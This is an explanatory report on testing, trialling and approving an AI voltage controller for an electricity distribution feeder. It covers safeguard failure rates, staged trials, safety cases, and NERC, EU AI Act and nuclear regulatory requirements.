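On a test bench, engineers can rerun each case with the safeguard switched off. The safeguard's intervention was necessary if the voltage then leaves its limits, and needless if it doesn't. In the first case, engineers can also measure the time to harm from the second run.

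The time to intervene runs from the start of the fault until the equipment has responded. The shortest margin between that response and the onset of harm matters more than the average margin. If harm begins 20 seconds after the fault starts, and the safeguard takes 6 seconds on average but 23 in one test, that test counts as a miss even though the safeguard eventually worked.

Needless interventions also have drawbacks. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* notes that researchers do not yet understand how far safety filters may limit the services that small generators and batteries provide to the grid. On the example feeder, the company can measure this effect by counting how many more hours the voltage is outside its limits with the filter than with the controller alone.

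One AI-based safeguard shows why a company needs both error rates. In *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, Saber, Refae and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to stop a line relay from tripping when an attacker falsifies its current readings. For one alternating-current relay, the network missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocked the relay in 0.5 per cent of real faults. The test included about 200 faults, so 0.5 per cent is a single fault, and the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the example feeder's overvoltage relay had a similar check, its PFD could rise from 0.01 to between 0.015 and 0.034. Saber and colleagues note that backup protection can clear a fault that the network wrongly blocks, though somewhat later.

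These error rates come from ordinary simulation. Saber and colleagues also tested the check on a real-time bench, but they ran the relay's logic inside the simulator instead of using a real relay, and they reported only the decision time, about 1.2 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the check is fast enough, but it adds no evidence that its decisions are correct.

### Do 300 tests support a PFD of 0.01?

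If the limiter catches all 300 varied faults, that is just enough to support its assumed PFD of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule from the previous section (3/300 = 0.01). If it misses one, the company would need 473 tests in total to support the same figure.

The tests have to differ from one another. A limiter with fixed rules normally gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating 10 faults 30 times each counts as only 10 tests. Ten passes support a claimed PFD no lower than 0.26.

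The test faults also have to resemble those that occur in service. Suppose 5 per cent of real harmful commands arrive while the other substation supplies the feeder, and the limiter misses all of them because it uses the wrong sensitivity. If none of the 300 tests includes that layout, the limiter can pass every test and still have a true PFD of at least 0.05. The company can reduce this risk by drawing faults at random from its hazard analysis, in proportion to how often it expects each one. Extra tests of rare but severe faults are still useful if engineers report them separately.

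Even if a safeguard passes all 300 fault tests, the result doesn't account for breakdowns. A week of tests on a new limiter can reveal design mistakes, but not a component that will fail unnoticed two years later. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) has to include both. If breakdowns account for 0.005 of an allowed 0.01, design mistakes can contribute at most 0.005, and the company needs about 600 tests without a miss to show that they don't exceed it.

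### Security testing of the installed system

The system on site may differ from the one on the bench. For example, an installer may have left a temporary firewall rule in place or connected a modem for the supplier. CISA and its partners recommend regular offensive security assessments, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The testers should start with full control of the AI's computer, because the safeguards have to work even after an attacker has taken it over. They then try to:

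- contact every other device on the control network
- send the limiter settings with a missing signature, a changed value or a used sequence number
- change the limiter's rules, the relay's settings or the inverters' curves
- use the AI's credentials from another computer
- send data into the control network through the one-way gateway

The system passes if the testers can do nothing except send four correctly signed settings to the limiter, and if the logs record every other attempt. Engineers should run the same attacks on the bench first, in case one disrupts an old device. The bench also needs its own signing keys, so that someone who steals a key from the laboratory can't sign settings for the real feeder.

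A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't give a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the result depends on the testers' skill and time, and a later attacker may know something the testers did not. The company should repeat the test after every change to the network, the AI or the limiter.

Staff also need to practise on site. Through its CI Fortify programme, CISA asks operators to rehearse replacing components and switching to manual operation, Infosecurity Magazine reported. On the example feeder, a crew could unplug the controller's real network link on a mild day, when the voltage is far from its limits, and confirm that every inverter switches to its curve.

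### Shadow operation

CISA and its partners advise testing first on dedicated infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then in production. They do not define how much testing is enough at each step, so the company has to set its own conditions.

Production testing can begin with shadow operation, in which the AI runs on live data and the company records its outputs without using them. On the example feeder, the inverters follow their fixed curve while the controller calculates a setting every 10 seconds and a copy of the limiter records whether it would have accepted each one. This reveals late readings, missing data and needless interventions that bench tests did not reproduce.

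A trial in which the AI's settings never reach the grid cannot show how the grid responds to them. Suppose the far-end voltage is 1.008 pu and the controller's target is 1.00 pu. The controller has learned that 1 Mvar changes the voltage by 0.02 pu, so it proposes absorbing another 0.4 Mvar. The proposal looks correct, but nobody applies it, so the voltage stays at 1.008 pu and the controller makes the same proposal 10 seconds later.

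If the line were really twice as sensitive, the same 0.4 Mvar would lower the voltage by 0.016 pu, to 0.992 pu. The controller would then reverse its setting and bring the voltage back to 1.008 pu, and the swing would repeat every 20 seconds. Months of shadow operation might not reveal this swing. Running the recorded conditions through the bench can, but only if the simulated line has the right sensitivity.

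During shadow operation, the controller should also receive the inverters' actual settings. If it calculates from its own earlier proposals, which the inverters never applied, its next proposals will be wrong.

### Advisory use and closed-loop control on one feeder

In advisory use, an operator applies some of the AI's proposals, and the company sees the grid respond to them for the first time. The controller could propose a small shift in the inverters' curve once an hour instead of a setting every 10 seconds. An engineer checks each proposal with a power-flow calculation before the operator applies it.

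Each accepted proposal tests the model of the line. On the sunny afternoon, moving the centre of the curve from 1.00 to 0.99 pu should lower the far-end voltage by about 0.004 pu. A fall of 0.006 pu would suggest the line is twice as sensitive as the model assumes. Because a single reading can be wrong by 0.002 pu, the company has to average the results of many changes. Hourly changes still provide little evidence of how the controller behaves when it acts every 10 seconds.

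Closed-loop control should therefore start on one feeder with limits so tight that the AI can do little harm even if every setting is wrong. The inverters keep following their curve, and the AI may add or subtract at most 0.2 Mvar in total. On the sunny afternoon, the curve alone holds the far end at about 1.039 pu, and the worst AI setting could raise this to at most 1.043 pu. In these conditions, the company can widen the range to about 0.5 Mvar before it has to rely on the limiter to stop a wrong setting from taking the voltage past 1.05 pu.

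| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The safeguards have passed all fault-injection and security tests | The AI's computer sends anything to live equipment, or more than 1 per cent of its settings in a day are late |
| Advisory use | 90 days of shadow operation have included clear, cloudy and stormy weather, and engineers can explain every setting the limiter would have blocked | A proposal would have breached a limit, or the average voltage change differs from the prediction by more than a quarter |
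| Closed loop within 0.2 Mvar | 50 accepted proposals have had the expected effect, and the cut-link test on site has succeeded | The voltage leaves its limits, a safeguard misses a fault, or the fallback starts for an unknown reason |
| Closed loop within 0.5 Mvar, then 1 and 2 | 60 days at the previous range have passed without a stop | Any of the same events occurs, or needless interventions cancel out the AI's benefit |

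After a stop, the inverters return to their curve while engineers look for the cause. If they change the AI or a safeguard, they bench-test the new version before restarting the trial.

Sixty days without a failure can only show that failures happen no more than about once every 20 days, so the trial cannot confirm that harmful commands are as rare as the risk calculation assumes. The trial is much better at finding mistakes in the installation and in the model of the line. A second feeder may have different mistakes, so the company should repeat the on-site tests there and restart the trial within the 0.2 Mvar limit.

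## Deciding whether to deploy: evidence and legal requirements

By the end of a trial, the company has risk calculations, bench results and months of operating data. Someone must then decide whether this evidence justifies giving the controller its full range and whether the law allows it. All figures for the example feeder in this section are illustrative.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim must be one that a test could disprove, such as "the relay opens within 6 seconds of the voltage passing 1.06 pu". The evidence is a test record, drawing or calculation. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and engineers can easily leave it out because it seems obvious to them.

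*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a proposed system in which AI picks out particular items of nuclear waste from images. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of them, while the existing manual process has not miscategorised any waste. A gamma detector that does not use AI then checks the items the AI picked out. It can catch the AI's mistakes about those items but provides no evidence about the items the AI missed, so the safety case would need a separate argument for them.

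For the example feeder, the main claim might be that the controller damages customers' equipment at most once in 10,000 years, as long as the feeder stays within its approved conditions. Five smaller claims support the main claim.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands arrive at most once a year | The tests cover the conditions expected on this line | Simulated days, with failures counted for each condition |
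| The limiter misses at most 1 in 100 | The tests limit design mistakes, and maintenance limits breakdowns | 600 varied faults without a miss, maintenance records |
| The relay misses at most 1 in 100 | It measures the voltage itself and needs no command | Bench timings, annual tests |
| The controller, limiter and relay do not fail together | They share no sensor, power supply or password | Drawings, site inspection, security tests |
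| Withdrawing the AI does not damage equipment | The inverters' own curve is adequate for long periods | Simulated year, cut-link test on site |

As in the earlier risk calculation, the first three claims together just meet the target without the operator.

A case for the AI also needs to compare it with the alternatives. British nuclear law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR expects them to compare the benefits and risks of AI with those of other options over the system's lifetime. On the example feeder, a manager could reasonably reject the AI even if it met the damage target, because its advantage over the optimiser is small.

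### One shared sensor defeats the claim

Suppose an inspector traces the wiring on site and finds that the installer connected the limiter to the same far-end meter as the controller. On the bench, the two devices had separate readings, so the limiter passed all 600 tests.

The test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim because they assumed that the limiter had a true reading. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater. The limiter cannot stop commands caused by a fault in that meter. If one harmful command in ten has this cause, the frequency of damage is

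0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0011 a year

or about once in 900 years, which misses the target by a wide margin. Another thousand tests on the same bench would not help, and neither would retraining the controller, which responds correctly to a false reading.

The company can immediately return the AI to the trial's first range of 0.2 Mvar. Enforcing that limit requires no voltage reading, and the voltage stayed below 1.05 pu in the trial's worst case.

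The permanent repair is a separate meter for the limiter. If the company buys the same model, 5 per cent of meter faults might affect both, for example through a shared calibration error. The limiter would then miss about 6 per cent of the harmful commands that meter faults cause, and the frequency of damage would be

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.00015 a year

or about once in 6,700 years. The feeder would still miss its target, because the original calculation had no margin to spare. Testing the relay every six months instead of every year would roughly halve its PFD, provided that hidden breakdowns account for nearly all of it. That would bring the figure to about once in 13,000 years. A different type of meter would improve it further.

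Engineers then repeat the sensor-fault tests with the equipment wired as it is on site. They should also identify any other evidence that depends on the test bench matching the site, since the same installer may have made other changes.

### Who decides and who reviews

The manager responsible for operating the feeder, who has the authority to refuse and will be accountable for the result, should decide whether to deploy. A project manager with a deadline, or a vendor awaiting payment, has too strong an interest in approval. ONR notes that nuclear operators may delegate some governance tasks to suppliers but remain legally accountable.

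The reviewers should not have designed or trained the controller, and should not report to anyone who did. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level rises, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. Reviewers need access to the site and the raw test results, and the right to order their own tests. They should look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong, and the wiring is a good place to start. If the manager overrules them, the safety case should record the reasons.

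Good reviewers may be hard to find. Participants in ONR's project concluded that both operators and regulators need people who understand AI as well as the particular plant. A small distribution company may have to hire an outside reviewer, but its own staff still need to know enough to question the advice. Control-room staff should also review any claim about what they will notice or do.

Approval can come with conditions. When the AI's reliability is uncertain, ONR recommends strict controls in early operation, some of which the operator may later relax if experience shows they are unnecessary. For the feeder, the manager might approve 0.5 Mvar for a year and ask for another case before allowing 2 Mvar.

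### What the vendor has to disclose

The company cannot write the safety case without information that only the vendor has. Before it signs a contract, it should require the vendor to disclose:

- the range of voltages, weather and line layouts in the training and test data
- the number of tests and failures in each condition
- the exact version of the model and its software, and the origin of any third-party model, data or code
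- every outside connection that the product needs
- whether the model can change in service, and how the vendor delivers and reverses updates
- faults that other customers have reported

Vendors may refuse to disclose some of this information to protect trade secrets. If the safety case does not rely on the AI to reduce risk, the company does not need details of the model's design, but it still needs version numbers and advance notice of updates, because an unannounced update could invalidate all earlier test results. For disputed items, an independent laboratory could examine the product under a confidentiality agreement and report its findings to the company.

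This evidence covers the product but not its installation, so even flawless vendor tests would not show whether the limiter was connected to the wrong meter. EPRI also plans to separate product evidence from installation evidence in the SAFERai.power templates.

The contract should also give the company full access to the product's logs. An expert quoted in Utility Dive's October newsletter *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Such a company could not investigate a harmful command or show a regulator that it had fixed the cause.

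### Changes that need fresh approval

ONR advises operators to work out how each change affects the system's inputs, data quality, model behaviour and safety functions, because not every change requires complete revalidation. The table applies this to the example feeder.

| Change | What the company does first | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer labels on the operator's screen | Checks the display | No |
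| Security patch on the controller's computer | Replays a recorded day and repeats the security tests | Only if a result changes |
| Retrained model | Repeats the model tests, the bench tests and the restricted trial | Yes |
| New meter type or limiter software | Repeats the fault tests and the search for shared causes | Yes |
| Fourth solar plant | Repeats the hazard analysis and the risk calculation | Yes |
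| Supply from a substation that the tests did not cover | Uses the fallback curve until tests cover it | Yes |
| Same product on another feeder | Reuses the product evidence and repeats the site tests | Yes |

Drift can occur without any of these changes, so the approval should state measurable conditions and lapse when the feeder no longer meets them. For example, if the approval is based on 1 Mvar changing the voltage by 0.02 pu ±25%, a measured change of 0.026 pu would return the feeder to its fallback until engineers had reviewed the case.

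Relaxing a safeguard also requires approval. An engineer who raises the limiter's bounds after repeated needless interventions changes the case for deployment as much as one who retrains the model.

### NERC's mandatory standards

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are legally binding on the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system. NERC develops and enforces them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Canadian provinces adopt the standards under their own laws.

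No NERC standard in force appears to set requirements specifically for AI. NERC's CIP cyber-security standards apply to an AI component because of what it connects to. Mondaq (2026), a legal overview for power generators, lists CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010 among the standards that AI must comply with when it interacts with OT.

| Standard | Subject | Effect on an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 and CIP-007 | Access and system security | The company controls its connections, accounts, open ports and patches |
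| CIP-010 | Change control | The company authorises changes to the approved software and checks that security controls still work |
| CIP-013 | Suppliers | Purchasing plans cover vendors' incident notices, known vulnerabilities, remote access and proof that software is genuine |
| CIP-003-9 | Security management, including lower-impact sites | The company also controls vendors' remote access at these sites |
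| CIP-012-2 | Links between control centres | The company protects data that the AI receives from another control centre |

CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the March *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that monitor compliance. The July letter (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date of CIP-012-2. FERC (2026) published a rule on CIP-003-11, a later version of CIP-003-9, on 24 March.

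These standards concern security, so a controller could comply with all of them and still set the wrong voltage. They also don't clearly cover retraining. The record of approved software under CIP-010 covers operating systems, applications, custom software, ports and patches, but does not list a model's trained weights. A company could replace the weights, leave the software alone and argue that nothing had changed. Recording the model file as custom software would be safer. In a white paper on field-testing new technology, NERC has acknowledged that conflicting interpretations of the standards can make adoption harder.

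Mondaq warns that unintentional violations can also bring substantial penalties, and leaves open whether a violation caused by AI carries the same legal exposure as one caused by a human decision. A company should assume it does, because the company is responsible for complying however it makes its decisions.

Federal AI policy adds few compliance requirements for companies. The current administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI risks in January 2025. A June 2026 order directs federal agencies to help infrastructure operators defend against AI-enabled attacks, according to Mondaq, but sets no tests for AI that the operators install themselves.

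### State inquiries

At 12.47 kV, the example feeder normally falls outside NERC's standards, so a state regulator would oversee it. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq.

The following month, New York issued an order that, as WXXI News describes it, requests information from companies and does not set a safety test. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the order an audit. The first reports are due in mid-November 2026, and the commission will use them to consider what rules it needs. A state official called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk.

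Arizona opened its inquiry earlier and is asking for less. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), the commissioner opened it on 24 March. She asked electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in planning, forecasting, storm response and purchasing, and promised a workshop before the end of the year. The notice gives efficiency as much emphasis as security.

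Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state regulator in October. They want details of each AI system, its human oversight and any outside vendors, WSHU reported. The petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). It creates no duty for either company unless the regulator acts on it.

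### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding, AI-specific requirements. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Act's introduction describes these components more narrowly, as ones that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function. It excludes components that serve only cyber security. The table gives a likely reading, which a regulator or court might not share.

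| AI use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that decides when a relay trips | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Example feeder's controller | Probably | A failure could damage customers' property, though the controller's main job is voltage control |
| Review of outage requests | Unclear | A wrong approval could endanger people, but the tool may only prepare work for a human reviewer |
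| Demand forecast for buying electricity | Probably not | An error mainly costs money |
| Detector used only to find cyberattacks | No | The introduction excludes it |

A use on the list can be excluded from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment that the use qualifies for this exception. The exception would be hard to claim for a closed-loop controller.

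For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The provider must also make the system suitably accurate, robust and cyber secure. The power company that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. A power company that builds its own controller has both sets of duties.

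Providers of AI for electricity supply normally assess their own conformity, without an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and some retraining is likely to count as one.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. A system on the market or in service before the new date generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a controller in 2027 may therefore avoid the duties until the controller's first major redesign. It would still be sensible to collect the required evidence from the start, because nobody can reconstruct missing training records later.

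### Nuclear power as a stricter comparison

Nuclear regulators require operators to show that they have adequately controlled the risks of their activities. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles on AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and approval by one regulator does not bind the others.

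CNSC, ONR and NRC sort AI by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. AI that optimises control or protection may belong in the most demanding group, where people might not be able to check an output in time. In that group, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failure. The regulators know of no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure, and they doubt that testing alone can provide significant assurance for most AI systems. That leaves relying on a more robust system, as the example feeder's safety case does.

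They also warn about indirect harm. In their example, an AI tool recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine, the turbine trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and place a demand on its safety systems. A review of the maintenance tool alone would probably rate it as low-risk.

In October 2024, the American regulator, NRC, published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found them generally sufficient for AI, although some areas might need clarification. NRC is now working with French and German organisations on language-processing tools for regulators' own work, such as analysing event reports. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence" in its communications after an executive order of 29 September, so a search for its current position needs the new term.

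Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and its partners spent seven months examining AI that inspects welds and AI that characterises nuclear waste. They found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with existing regulation, though ONR (2026) stresses that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. The weld inspections aim to detect 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence, so the rest of the inspection process has to deal with those missed.

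Research commissioned by ONR was more cautious, finding no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It did conclude that AI could work in many nuclear applications alongside non-AI technology. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes a programme of work for ONR. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an international group has written a mock safety case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. The mock case gives regulators useful practice but does not license any AI system for use.

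### Are the existing rules enough?

The nuclear reviews are the best evidence that existing rules can cover AI. A law that sets the results an operator must achieve applies equally to a relay and a neural network, and it does not need rewriting for each new kind of model. Separate AI laws can also conflict. Mondaq describes a growing patchwork of state and federal initiatives that makes compliance uncertain for companies operating in several states.

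However, the nuclear argument depends on a regulator that can demand a safety case and reject a poor one. A voltage controller on an American distribution line usually gets no such review. IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the state inquiries show that regulators are still finding out which AI systems companies use. Even on the bulk power system, most of the OT used for generation, transmission and balancing falls outside the CIP standards' medium- and high-impact categories, which carry the stricter requirements, according to an unofficial copy of a roadmap attributed to NERC (2026).

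Supporters of AI-specific rules can point to risks that ordinary change control may miss, such as retraining and drift. The EU's requirements for data, logs and reassessment address these risks better than NERC's standards do. The weak point of the EU requirements is self-assessment, because a provider could complete all the paperwork for a controller that, once installed, shares a voltage sensor with its limiter.

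Requiring an independently reviewed safety case for any automatic controller whose failure could injure people or damage equipment, whether or not it contains AI, would probably improve safety more than a general AI law. Regulators could also require fresh approval for specified changes, including retraining. Forecasting tools would be exempt, and the reviewer would have a reason to inspect the feeder's wiring. The main obstacle is staffing, since each regulator would need people who can recognize an unsound safety case even when it is well written.
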